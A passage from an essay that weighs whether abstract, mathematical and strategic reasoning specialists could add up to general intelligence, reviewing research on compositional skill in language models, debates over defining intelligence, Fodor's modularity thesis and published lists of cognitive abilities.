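Checking helps only if the checker is more likely to reject a wrong result than a correct one. The formula also holds only if a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That is a reasonable assumption for careless slips, but a system that has misread the rules of the sale may well misread them again.

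Bidding in the auction is also hard to assess. Someone can verify the derivation of the two-thirds rule line by line, but the outcome of one sale is poor evidence of a bid's quality, because a foolishly low bid wins if both rivals happen to place little value on the item.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, studied how language models check their own work on mathematics problems of graded difficulty. In about 38% of the wrong answers that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave to the easiest problems, it had found the right answer and then abandoned it. Sun and colleagues don't report how many errors the model corrected by checking, so this doesn't show that checking did more harm than good. They also gave several models up to 32 attempts at each problem. The chance that at least one attempt was right approached 100% on easy problems but was zero on the hardest problems of one type.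 Retrying can't help any system with a step it never gets right, though today's models are stronger and would presumably start to fail at a higher level of difficulty.

Combining tasks may also make each of them harder. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) tested models on prompts that combined several tasks, each of which the model had solved in three out of three separate attempts. Accuracy fell on every dataset except two that require little reasoning. The models rarely ran out of space, so length was not the main cause. Part of the drop may come from how the tasks were selected, since a model that solves a task 80% of the time will pass three attempts in a row about half the time.

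### Early tests of combined skills

Nobody can train or test a model on every combination of skills, since a list of 100 skills contains 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) used this fact to test chatbots by repeatedly picking a random set of *k* skills from a list of *N* and asking for a text that used them all. The number of possible sets grows roughly like *N*^*k*, so even for modest *k* a model is unlikely to have seen anything similar in training. However, a text can display several skills side by side, whereas each step in the auction depends on the results of others.

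Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied tasks with steps that depend on earlier ones, such as multiplying whole numbers. They represented each calculation as a graph of steps and found that accuracy could fall as the graph became more complex. Since then, reinforcement learning has greatly improved the reasoning of language models, and researchers have begun to study which training teaches a model to combine what it knows. But Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, write that models capable of superhuman work are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

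### Training on the parts and training on the whole

Sun and colleagues tested the second premise quite directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two mathematical skills separately, then gave it problems that required both. In one case, the skills were finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The combined problems asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The two polynomials factorise as (*x*² + 1)(*x*³ − 1) and (*x*² + 1)(*x*² − 4), so the answer is *x*² + 1.

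Across five pairs of skills, the model often scored above 69% on the separate skills after training, but its scores on problems that combined them mostly rose by only a few points. The two most successful pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. When Sun and colleagues replaced one of the skills in these pairs with a related one, the gains shrank, so having the right skills made some difference.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that the model failed because nothing in its training rewarded combining the skills. They taught another small model 25 functions that change strings of letters. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another writes a string several times. Applying the first to "noon" gives "non", and writing that twice gives "nonnon". Reversing the order gives "nonon", so the model had to keep track of how the functions were combined.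 The functions had meaningless names, so the model also had to remember what each one did.

Yuan and colleagues then trained copies of this model in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage of training:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
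| Fine-tuning on correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on single functions solved about 90% of single-function problems, so it could apply the functions individually but not together. Most of its mistakes on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination altogether or getting the nesting of the functions wrong. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model no longer ignored the combination, and most of its remaining mistakes were errors in applying a single function.

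He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry in tasks that involve updating lists and other data structures. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, counting from 0, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. A combined task might add two more steps, deleting the number at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3. Training on single-step tasks often improved performance on those tasks but did little for combined ones, while training on combined tasks improved both.

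The gap was widest in tasks that combine the results of separate lines of work at the end. Models trained on single steps did those steps almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Models trained on the whole task did much better, though they also got worse on longer problems. The auction has this structure because the final bid depends on the rule, the calculation and the prediction about the rivals.

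He and colleagues also explain why practice on parts can fail. A model's chance of failing a combined task is at most its error rate on single steps multiplied by a coverage factor, which is large if full solutions often involve situations that are rare in single-step practice. Suppose a model gets 1% of its practice steps wrong, and one kind of step makes up 2% of the practice but occurs in every combined task. If all the errors fall on that kind of step, the model gets it wrong half the time, and so fails at least half the combined tasks. Some situations never arise in single-step practice, such as having to choose which of several unfinished lines of work to continue, so even perfect accuracy on single steps does not guarantee any success on combined tasks that involve them.

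Training a model on separate skills does not always enable it to use them together, as an experiment with chess shows. A chess position can be written in one line of compact notation or drawn as a board. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) describes a model trained to convert the notation into a board, to reason about the board and to convert a board back into notation. When the model had to do all three in sequence, it almost never produced an exactly correct answer. A model trained on the full sequence was exactly correct 91% of the time.

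### How much practice in combining is needed

A developer can't supply practice for every combination, so the amount of training needed for joint use depends on how well practice with some combinations carries over to others. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, joined problems so that solving each one required the answer to the one before. Training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% in a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion.

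The skill of combining other skills can also carry over to a different kind of task. Yuan and colleagues tested some of their models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. None of the models had practised it with reinforcement learning. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of the three-number puzzles. With additional training on combining string functions, it solved 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. A system may thus learn to combine skills in one field and then do so in another, provided it already has the individual skills needed there.

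Learning separate skills does not always bring the ability to combine them. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) used grid puzzles much like those in ARC, which the model answers by writing a program from 119 basic operations. When the model had been trained only on single operations, reinforcement learning left its success rate on two-operation puzzles at 0%, even with 64 attempts at each. Adding 250 worked examples of two-operation programs raised the rate to 33.6%.

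The useful examples combined operations that no single operation could replace, such as recolouring and rotating a grid. Examples with a single-operation shortcut taught the models almost nothing about combining. For instance, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is already a single operation. Practice also carried over poorly to longer programs. With 500 examples of three-operation programs, success on three-operation puzzles rose from 1% to 10.6%, but on four-operation puzzles only from 1.4% to 2.4%.

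These results look less encouraging than those of Yuan and colleagues, possibly because the tasks differ. In the string problems, the model is told which functions to apply and in what order, but in the grid puzzles it has to work this out. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) also describes it as crucial to recognise the combination and match each skill to the right step. The auction resembles the grid puzzles because nobody tells the newcomer that the sale calls for probability theory.

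Reinforcement learning also needs some successes to reward. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 1.6%. In an experiment from *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions left accuracy below 3%. Training the model first on examples of combinations brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

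Software around a model can do some of the combining. Zhang and colleagues trained models inside a harness, a program that controls what text a model sees and lets it pass parts of a task to fresh copies of itself. For example, a model in a harness can split thousands of lines of text into small batches to classify them. Models trained this way on short tasks often did well on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model improved less without a harness. This works when a problem breaks into familiar pieces that a model can solve separately. The steps in the auction affect one another, so it is unclear how much a harness would help there.

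### Recombining known methods and inventing new ones

In every experiment described so far, someone who knew all the parts could solve the problem by arranging them correctly. Other problems require a method that none of the parts contains, and Sun and colleagues tried to test these too. In one of their examples, the training problems ask how many five-letter words one can form from three Cs, two As and two Ts, which a solver can work out by going through the cases one at a time. The test problems ask for the number of words of length *n* when each of three letters is available *n* − 1 times. Going through the cases now takes far too long, but there is a shortcut. With unlimited letters, there would be 3^*n* words, and the only ones that break the limit are the three that repeat a single letter. The answer is therefore 3^*n* − 3, or 240 when *n* is 5.

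Reinforcement learning on the familiar methods hardly helped with problems of this kind, and accuracy often stayed at 0%. Accuracy on one set rose by 10 points, but only on easy versions where the old method still worked. On another, it fell from 70% to 40%, apparently because training had reinforced the wrong method. Sun and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and one other small model, and counting everything and then subtracting is a standard technique that may have been in the original training data of both. The experiment mainly shows that practising one method can make a model less likely to try another. It provides little evidence about whether the strongest current systems can invent methods.

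Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning ever produces something new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. Some learned to work forwards from the start, some learned to work backwards from the result, and some learned both methods. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50 or 60%, but models that knew both reached at least 95%. They improved mainly by learning which method suits which problem, and no new method appeared. This is selection rather than joint use, because each problem needed only one method.

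Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, say that their model acquired new skills. On problems with five nested functions, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly 1,000. If reinforcement learning had only made rare successes more common, the original model should have caught up given enough attempts. A model that succeeds 0.3% of the time, for example, has a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that had learned only elementary rules for rewriting symbols.

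Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues count a new way of combining old skills as one, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat better chaining of steps as an improvement to an existing method. Neither experiment shows a model inventing a method that isn't built from skills it already had.

Whether a problem calls for invention depends on what the solver already knows. The two-thirds rule rests on the idea of looking for a way of bidding that is best for each bidder when all the others use it too. A newcomer who knows some probability and calculus has to invent this idea unless they have already learned it, in which case they only have to recombine what they know.

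### What this means for the second premise

The second premise, that having each mode brings the ability to use them together, is false as a general rule. Models can do very well on each part of a problem and still fail almost completely on the whole. But a system does not need separate training for every problem to combine its skills. If it has learned to combine them in one setting, it can sometimes do so in another, and a few hundred well-chosen examples can make a large difference.

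Three specialists trained separately are the least likely to combine the modes well, because none has been trained to use the others' results. A single language model has a better chance, because its training text includes worked solutions that mix the modes, such as those in textbooks on auctions. This also makes the model harder to test, since it may recall the two-thirds rule instead of deriving it.

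None of these experiments combines abstract, mathematical and strategic reasoning. Most of them use tasks in which every step has one correct result, so the researchers can reward right answers and locate mistakes. A prediction about rival bidders is harder to check, because the best bid depends on who the rivals are and the result of a single sale is weak evidence of whether the prediction was good.

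A suitable test would use auctions with altered rules, so that memory helps little, and measure each mode separately on the same auctions. The system would have to identify the rule, calculate the best bid against rivals whose behaviour it already knows, and predict what real rivals will bid. If it succeeded at each task 90% of the time and the failures were independent, it should choose a good bid in about 73% of auctions that require all three. A much lower score would mean that the system had the three modes but could not use them together.

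## Whether a collection of specialists amounts to general intelligence

A system could pass that test and still consist of narrow parts that happen to work well together on auctions. Whether a large enough collection of such parts would be generally intelligent depends partly on what general intelligence is. Researchers have recently debated this with language models in mind, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether the human mind is itself a collection of specialists.

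### Doing more with less

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes capability from intelligence. A calculator is capable because it contains many efficient procedures for arithmetic, but it isn't intelligent, because it can't detect similarities between its procedures or adapt one to a new purpose. The paper defines intelligence as a general capacity to learn and to solve problems quickly and economically, using concepts that are easy to modify and reuse. An intelligent person does "more with less", explaining more and more with a modest set of ideas, while a system that can extend its range only by adding parts does "more with more".

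Their main example is the inverse square law. Light from a small lamp spreads over a sphere with an area of 4π*r*² at distance *r*. At twice the distance, the same light covers four times the area, so it is a quarter as bright. Someone who understands this can apply the same idea to sound, gravity and the force between electric charges. A collection of specialists might instead have a separate table of measurements for each of the four. Even if every table were accurate, the tables would not help with a fifth quantity.

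The argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to solve a broad range of problems by modifying and reusing a few ideas.
2. A collection of specialists extends its range only by adding specialists.
3. Therefore, a collection of specialists is not intelligent, however many problems it can solve.

Krakauer and colleagues apply this to mathematicians, who in their view are not "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". Mathematicians are often rather poor at calculating and work largely by analogy. Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned to pair arbitrary symbols, where the right pairing depended on a context that nobody pointed out. Both could work out the context by trial and error, and their brain activity then showed a similar structure. But people who were told the explanation reached the same state within minutes. Krakauer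 and colleagues consider this difference the most important one, and a test of finished performance would miss it.

The second premise is true only of collections whose members share nothing. Specialists made from one language model have many skills in common, so a developer who adds another may not have to start from scratch. The argument works best against a collection of separate parts, which is the kind its main critic defends.

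### Are human experts any different?

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that the standard would exclude most human thinking. His argument is about consistency:

1. Human experts are intelligent.
2. Their expertise consists mostly of a large store of narrow patterns, learned separately, and owes little to compact general ideas.
3. Anyone who counts such expertise as intelligence in people must also count it in machines.
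4. Therefore, a large enough collection of artificial specialists would be generally intelligent.

He calls such a collection an "archipelago of experts". It would have millions of modules, each excellent at one thing, such as planning a supply chain or reading legal documents. The modules would share no principles or ways of representing information.

Some of his evidence concerns analogy. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined and a large force would set off the mines, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. The participants were then given a problem about a patient with a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions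 so that they meet at the tumour.

Kilov reports that few people made the connection unprompted. In one experiment, where the story was part of a memory task, 3 of 15 participants (20%) found the solution, and perhaps only one of them had noticed the analogy. In another, 35 to 43% succeeded without a hint. When the researchers told participants to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another.

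A result of 3 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 48%, but the effect of the hint is too large to be an accident of small samples. It is less clear what the effect means. The participants were bad at noticing that the story was relevant, but most could use it once they were told. They still had to work out that the rays correspond to the army and the healthy tissue to the mined roads. A military specialist and a medical specialist with no common way of representing problems could not do this, even with a hint.

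Another study Kilov cites is better evidence for his view because it concerns applying an idea. Laura Novick and Keith Holyoak taught students to solve a problem about garden plants by finding a least common multiple, then gave them similar problems about marching bands and boxes of cookies. A simple example is finding the smallest band that has one player left over when it lines up in rows of 3, 4 or 6. The least common multiple is 12, so the answer is 13. Even when the researchers told the students which numbers corresponded, only 50 to 68% succeeded. Kilov concludes that analogy requires knowledge of the particular subject. That seems right, but at least half the students transferred a method after studying a single problem.

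The rest of his evidence concerns experts. Surgeons who are skilled at one procedure don't automatically do well at a closely related one. In one study, surgeons' years of practice and number of keyhole operations didn't predict their performance on a keyhole surgery simulator; only earlier practice on the same simulator did. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart patients. Chess experts remember positions from real games much better than novices do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random.

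Expertise can even make people less flexible. In studies of chess, experts who had solved four puzzles with the same motif used it again on a fifth and missed a better solution that less experienced players found. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes.

Kilov also cites a 1998 chess event in which players had computer help. Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier. Kilov infers that Kasparov's superiority had come mainly from recognising patterns and calculating quickly, which computers could now do for both players. Six games are weak evidence for this. The computers may also have made both players so strong that differences in strategy rarely decided a game.

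Scientific discovery looks like a harder case for Kilov, since Krakauer and colleagues most admire the great unifying theories, but he argues that luck explains much of it. He cites a finding that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of publications. He compares scientists who make several major discoveries to people who toss a coin 20 times and get at least 15 heads, and says that about ten people in 10,000 would do so. The correct figure is about 207, which would leave even more room for luck.

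However, the comparison assumes that all scientists have the same chance of success, and random timing within careers doesn't show that. If each of one scientist's papers has a 10% chance of being important and each of another's has a 1% chance, both will succeed at random times, but the first will succeed about ten times as often. Kilov also accepts that some unifications, including the inverse square law, really do more with less, and claims only that they are rare.

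### Learning a new field

The weakness in Kilov's argument is that it compares machines only with what experts have already learned. Surgeons had to learn surgery, and most could have learned neurology or bridge instead. The studies show that learning produces narrow skills, but the ability to learn could still be very broad. A fixed collection of specialists lacks this ability, which every human expert has, so it is not inconsistent to treat the two differently.

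*General intelligence*, an article on LessWrong, a community website about reasoning and AI, defines general intelligence by the ability to learn new fields. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but people can learn to build both, and AGI would likewise learn fields it knew nothing about when it was first switched on. The article contrasts this with AlphaGo, which could only choose legal moves in Go. A general system trying to win might also learn about sleep and telephones, and work out that phoning its human opponent at night would tire them.

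The article argues that very different tasks must share some mental work. Evolution did not prepare people separately for shipbuilding, calculus and space travel, yet they are better than chimpanzees at learning all of these. This is a good reason to think human learning has broadly useful components. As the article acknowledges, it doesn't show how many there are, so general learning could itself depend on a collection of components.

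Kilov could answer that competence is enough. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. If a drug stopped a brilliant engineer from forming long-term memories, the engineer would still seem intelligent. Current language models have a related limitation, and a fixed system could be intelligent in the same sense. But the engineer could still take in an unfamiliar problem and reason about it for the length of a conversation, which specialists could not do if they can solve only the kinds of problem they trained on.

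A fixed system can also appear to learn when it doesn't. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a LessWrong post about the dangers of AGI, describes a language model that is told a made-up word equals −1 and asked to add 3 to it. The model answers 2, although it has probably never seen the word. According to the post, the model needs only a ready-made routine for equations, with a blank for the variable's name. More abstract routines might have blanks for the type of equation or the branch of mathematics. The post denies that such a system is general, however many routines it has, because it can't make new ones.

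Filling a blank becomes harder to distinguish from making a new routine as the routines become more abstract. For example, a routine for finding the rule behind some examples would have a blank for the rule, and filling it would amount to learning a new skill.

Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, so his definition doesn't need to draw this line. He argues that a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Suppose system A trains a separate specialist for each field, using 10,000 examples every time. System B also needs 10,000 examples for its first field, but it reuses what it has learned and needs only 100 for each later one. To master 1,000 fields, A needs 10 million examples and B needs 109,900.

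The two systems might score identically in all 1,000 fields but differ in the next one, where A would need 10,000 examples and B only 100. Without a new specialist, A would fail there altogether. Chollet would call B more intelligent, and Krakauer and colleagues should agree, since B does more with less. Kilov's argument gives no reason to prefer either system until they are tested on the new field.

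### Generality in the process that builds specialists

A collection of specialists can change over time. Drexler notes that in AI development, learning and performance are usually separate. A company can release a program that never changes while other software trains its replacement on experience from thousands of copies. He treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and argues that a system of AI services could have this ability if one of them developed new services.

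Drexler outlines how this could work. The system represents tasks and services as points in an abstract space, where similar ones lie close together, and sends each task to a nearby service. If no service is suitable, a training procedure produces one. The first user has to wait for data collection and training, but later users don't. If training fails, other services look for a better design, training algorithm or data set. Drexler concludes that an integrated collection of services that can extend itself in this way would be general AI, even if no single agent in it had general abilities. Patchwork AGI also locates generality in a network, but one whose agents fill gaps mainly by finding or buying one another's skills.

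This answers the objection about fixed collections if the development services can work in any field. Those services would also be specialists, in tasks such as designing or testing a model. Drexler says that no single task in AI research requires universal competence. Even if that is true, the experiments on combining skills show that a system can do every part of a job well and still fail at the whole job.

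The system would also have to recognise when it lacks a suitable service. It might send the falling-price sale to a service that advises shoppers on when to buy discounted televisions. Waiting for a lower price often makes sense with a television, but in the sale it risks losing the item to a rival. Nothing in such a system guarantees that it would notice the mistake and train a new service.

The amount of data also matters. If a new disease has produced only 30 cases, a process that needs 10,000 examples can't build a specialist for it. Drexler suggests that a new service could start from an existing one for a similar task, which would reduce the data needed. The more the process reuses existing services, the closer it comes to system B. If human engineers have to do the difficult parts, the general intelligence belongs to the engineers and the software together. The software alone would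 then fit only the weaker claim, that it could help people build what is missing.

### Whether the human mind is made of modules

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor asked which mental processes are modular. For Fodor, the most important feature of a module is encapsulation, which means the module uses only its input and its own store of information. Visual illusions are the standard example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing in different directions at their ends, and one line looks longer even to someone who has just measured both. The visual system apparently doesn't use that knowledge.

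Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that general thought was not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his argument, which in slightly shortened form is:

1. When people form beliefs, anything they already believe could be relevant, and what they should conclude depends partly on how well it fits their beliefs as a whole.
2. An encapsulated system cannot do this, because it has no access to most of those beliefs.
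3. Modules are encapsulated.
4. Therefore, the systems that form beliefs are not modules.

Fodor's example comes from science, where "our botany constrains our astronomy" if anyone can find a connection between them. The unexpected bid of 80 in the auction is a more modest example. An encapsulated strategic specialist could not question the rule or the calculation.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Moderately massive modularity*, objects that science is a poor model of individual thought. Scientists work together for years, criticise one another and keep written records, while an ordinary person often has to form a belief within seconds. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar objection in *So how does the mind work*. A weaker version of Fodor's argument withstands these objections, because it assumes only that thought draws fairly widely on what a person knows.

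If an AGI must be able to do science, it needs to make the wide-ranging connections that Fodor described, even if few individuals make them. The scientific community is a collection of specialists, so a collection can evidently make such connections. But its members all have general intelligence, so its success doesn't show that a collection of narrow programs could do the same.

Another response is to relax the definition of a module. In later work, Carruthers allows a module to use some outside information, but not all of it. He argues that the mind must consist of such modules because unrestricted thought would take too long. For instance, a person with a million beliefs has about 500 billion pairs to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a system can have access to everything without examining everything, much as a library catalogue gives a reader access to books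 they will never open. The need for speed therefore doesn't show that the mind is modular. Fodor's conclusion also still holds for modules in his stricter sense.

### What chooses the specialist?

Fodor's second objection concerns what is called a selector in artificial systems. In a mind made entirely of modules, something has to send each input to the right one. If that selector handles every kind of input, it is not a specialised module. If it handles only some kinds, something else has to decide which inputs reach it, and the same question arises about that. *The Mind Almost Works That Way* sets out this regress and describes one way to stop it, which is to start from the senses and treat them as less modular than the rest of the mind.

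H. Clark Barrett suggests replacing the selector with a shared workspace, where each module would pick up only the information that matched its template, as an enzyme acts only on molecules of the right shape. *On the input problem for massive modularity* argues that the regress does not prove a fully modular mind impossible, and that directing information in practice is "a problem for everyone".

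The regress is not a serious obstacle for machines, because a part that can receive any input doesn't have to be able to solve every problem. An email filter can sort messages on every subject without understanding most of them. It is harder to sort unfamiliar problems correctly when their surface details are misleading. Gick and Holyoak's participants had the same trouble. A template for medical problems would not match a story about an army, and the hint acted as a selector by telling them which memory to use. This partly supports Kilov's picture, since people seem to choose among their ideas rather badly. But their success after the hint shows that the ideas themselves are less isolated than his islands.

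Something also has to combine the modules' results, and Carruthers proposes that language does this. Suppose one module registers that an object is in the corner with a long wall to its left, and another registers that it is near the red wall. Language can join these facts into one sentence, which the person can repeat in inner speech. The sentence then becomes an input for other modules, so thinking can continue in cycles.

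Carruthers gives another example of how modules might cooperate without a general-purpose manager. A man claims to have withdrawn money from a London bank today, and his partner wonders whether he is lying. The module for understanding other minds can't determine whether the bank was open. It can send other modules the question of whether he withdrew the money, receive the answer that he didn't because the banks were closed, and infer that he must know this too. Carruthers thinks simple principles of relevance could direct the questions and answers, creating a "virtual executive" with no separate part of the mind in charge.

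Carruthers's account is the most detailed one here of how specialists could produce flexible thought, but it relies on a good deal besides the specialists. He calls the mind only "moderately" massively modular because he accepts that conscious thought can combine ideas from any field. He also says that the ability to form new suppositions can't be the output of any module or set of modules, although he thinks it would require only small additions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about the role he gives to language, and finds little evidence from brain damage for modules in high-level thought. If Carruthers is right about people, a collection of artificial specialists would need at least a common language and a way of generating new ideas to test.

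### Disagreements about words and disagreements about facts

Some of these disputes are partly about the meaning of words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pietraszewski and Wertz argue in a 2022 paper that the two sides in the modularity debate mean different things by "module". Supporters mean any mechanism with a specialised function, while opponents mean an encapsulated one. Egeland replies that most supporters also expect a module to deal with a limited subject, so there is still a real question about how much of the mind works that way.

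"Intelligence" is similarly ambiguous. Kilov mostly means competence, while Chollet and Krakauer and colleagues mean something that includes learning. They could agree on everything a machine did and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. The definition of AGI then decides the matter:

| Standard for AGI | Fixed collection | Collection that can build new specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: the abilities of an educated adult | No, since it cannot store new memories | Possibly |
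| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Possibly, until the work changes | Possibly |
| Chollet: efficient acquisition of skills | No | Only if new specialists need little experience |
| Krakauer and colleagues: a few ideas, widely reused | No | Only if new specialists reuse what others have learned |

Kilov needs a definition like the charter's, under which it doesn't matter how a system does its work. Even then, a fixed collection would gradually fall behind as laws, products and jobs changed. A different problem for his opponents is that a system might be able to learn almost any subject and still be much less capable than a person, as the LessWrong article points out. Such a system would be general, but it would lack the human-level ability that most definitions of AGI require.

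Other disagreements are about what a collection could do. Kilov expects a very large collection to cover most of what matters, but nobody knows how many specialists that would take. Because skills can combine in so many ways, even millions of isolated modules could leave many combinations uncovered. Drexler's proposal depends on whether narrow development services can build a competent specialist for a field that nobody anticipated. Researchers could test that by choosing a new field after the system was complete and measuring how much data and human help the system needed.

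None of these positions gives much support to the idea that only three specialists would amount to general intelligence. Kilov's case for generality depends on having millions of them. Drexler's collection can start smaller, but it needs services for designing, training and testing new specialists. Abstract, mathematical and strategic reasoning might help with those services but do not themselves provide them.

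## What the three modes leave out

The argument's third premise is that abstract, mathematical and strategic reasoning together cover what general intelligence needs. One test is to compare the three modes with published lists of the abilities that make up general intelligence. The AI systems of 2026 provide a second, rougher test. Some became exceptionally good at abstract puzzles and mathematics, so their remaining weaknesses show which abilities they did not gain along with those two modes.

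### Two lists of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the tests psychologists give to people. The table shows an example of each, with scores out of 10 for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. A 10 means the model matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult.

| Ability | Example | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
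| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving probability and calculus problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
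| Vision | Tracing a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Naming the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |

On-the-spot reasoning and mathematics together cover most of the three modes. On-the-spot reasoning also includes what Hendrycks and colleagues call adaptation, which means working out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation and only half the credit for induction, so even its abstract reasoning was incomplete.

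The table is evidence against one possible defence of the premise, that high-level reasoning is too demanding for any system that lacks the other abilities. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in long-term memory storage. Between the two models, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning improved by 13 points in total, while storage and retrieval did not improve. Vision and hearing did improve, but that may be because OpenAI added them separately.

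Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divide the mind into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and monitoring it
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks

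The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several building blocks at once. The three modes fit into the two lists roughly as follows:

| | Ten abilities | Ten faculties |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, problem solving |
| Mathematical reasoning | Mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning, problem solving |
| Strategic reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Social cognition, executive functions |
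| Outside all three | General knowledge, reading and writing, working memory, storage, retrieval, vision, hearing, speed | Perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, metacognition |

The composites give the defender a better argument. Burnell and colleagues classify solving novel puzzles as problem solving, which requires a system to understand the problem, retrieve relevant knowledge, set sub-goals, plan and carry out the plan. A system that solves such puzzles must therefore have some attention, memory and ability to plan, but it needs only as much of each as the puzzle requires. For example, a grid puzzle fits on one page, and remembering last week's events doesn't help to solve it.

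The lists are also open to question. Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to artificial systems, and that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. People who are deaf or blind plainly have general intelligence, although they would lose points on the scale in the first table. So the fact that the three modes leave out a listed ability doesn't show that they are insufficient for general intelligence. The stronger argument against the premise is that some of the missing abilities are needed for things reasoning cannot do.

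### Why the missing abilities are not reasoning

Reasoning derives new information from information a system already has. Perception supplies that starting information. Hendrycks and colleagues' visual tests include deciding which flat pattern of squares cannot fold into a cube. A system that can't see the patterns has nothing to reason about, however good it is at geometry.

Long-term storage is separate for a similar reason. Someone who remembers nothing of yesterday's meeting cannot work out the other person's name by reasoning. Burnell and colleagues call this ability memory and distinguish it from learning. Suppose a clinic tells its AI assistant on Monday that a form has changed. If the assistant still uses the old form that afternoon, it has failed to learn. If it uses the new form on Monday but the old one on Friday, it has learned the change and then forgotten it. Continual learning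 requires both abilities, because it means acquiring and keeping knowledge and skills after training has ended.

Abstract reasoning overlaps with learning, since a solver who finds the rule behind a puzzle has learned something. But a language model that infers a rule from three pairs of grids normally keeps it only while the grids are in its context, the text it is currently processing. Its weights don't change, so it has to infer the rule again the next time it is given the puzzle. Burnell and colleagues also include kinds of learning that involve little inference, such as improving a skill through practice or by watching somebody else. In people, the ability to learn skills can vary independently of the ability to learn facts.

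Metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, is harder to separate because it sounds like a kind of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues concede that self-knowledge could count as a special case of knowledge about the world. But a system can reason well and still misjudge how reliable its premises are. Suppose it says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, and 60 are right. Every answer may follow logically from what the system recalled, and its only fault may be that it trusted its recall too much.

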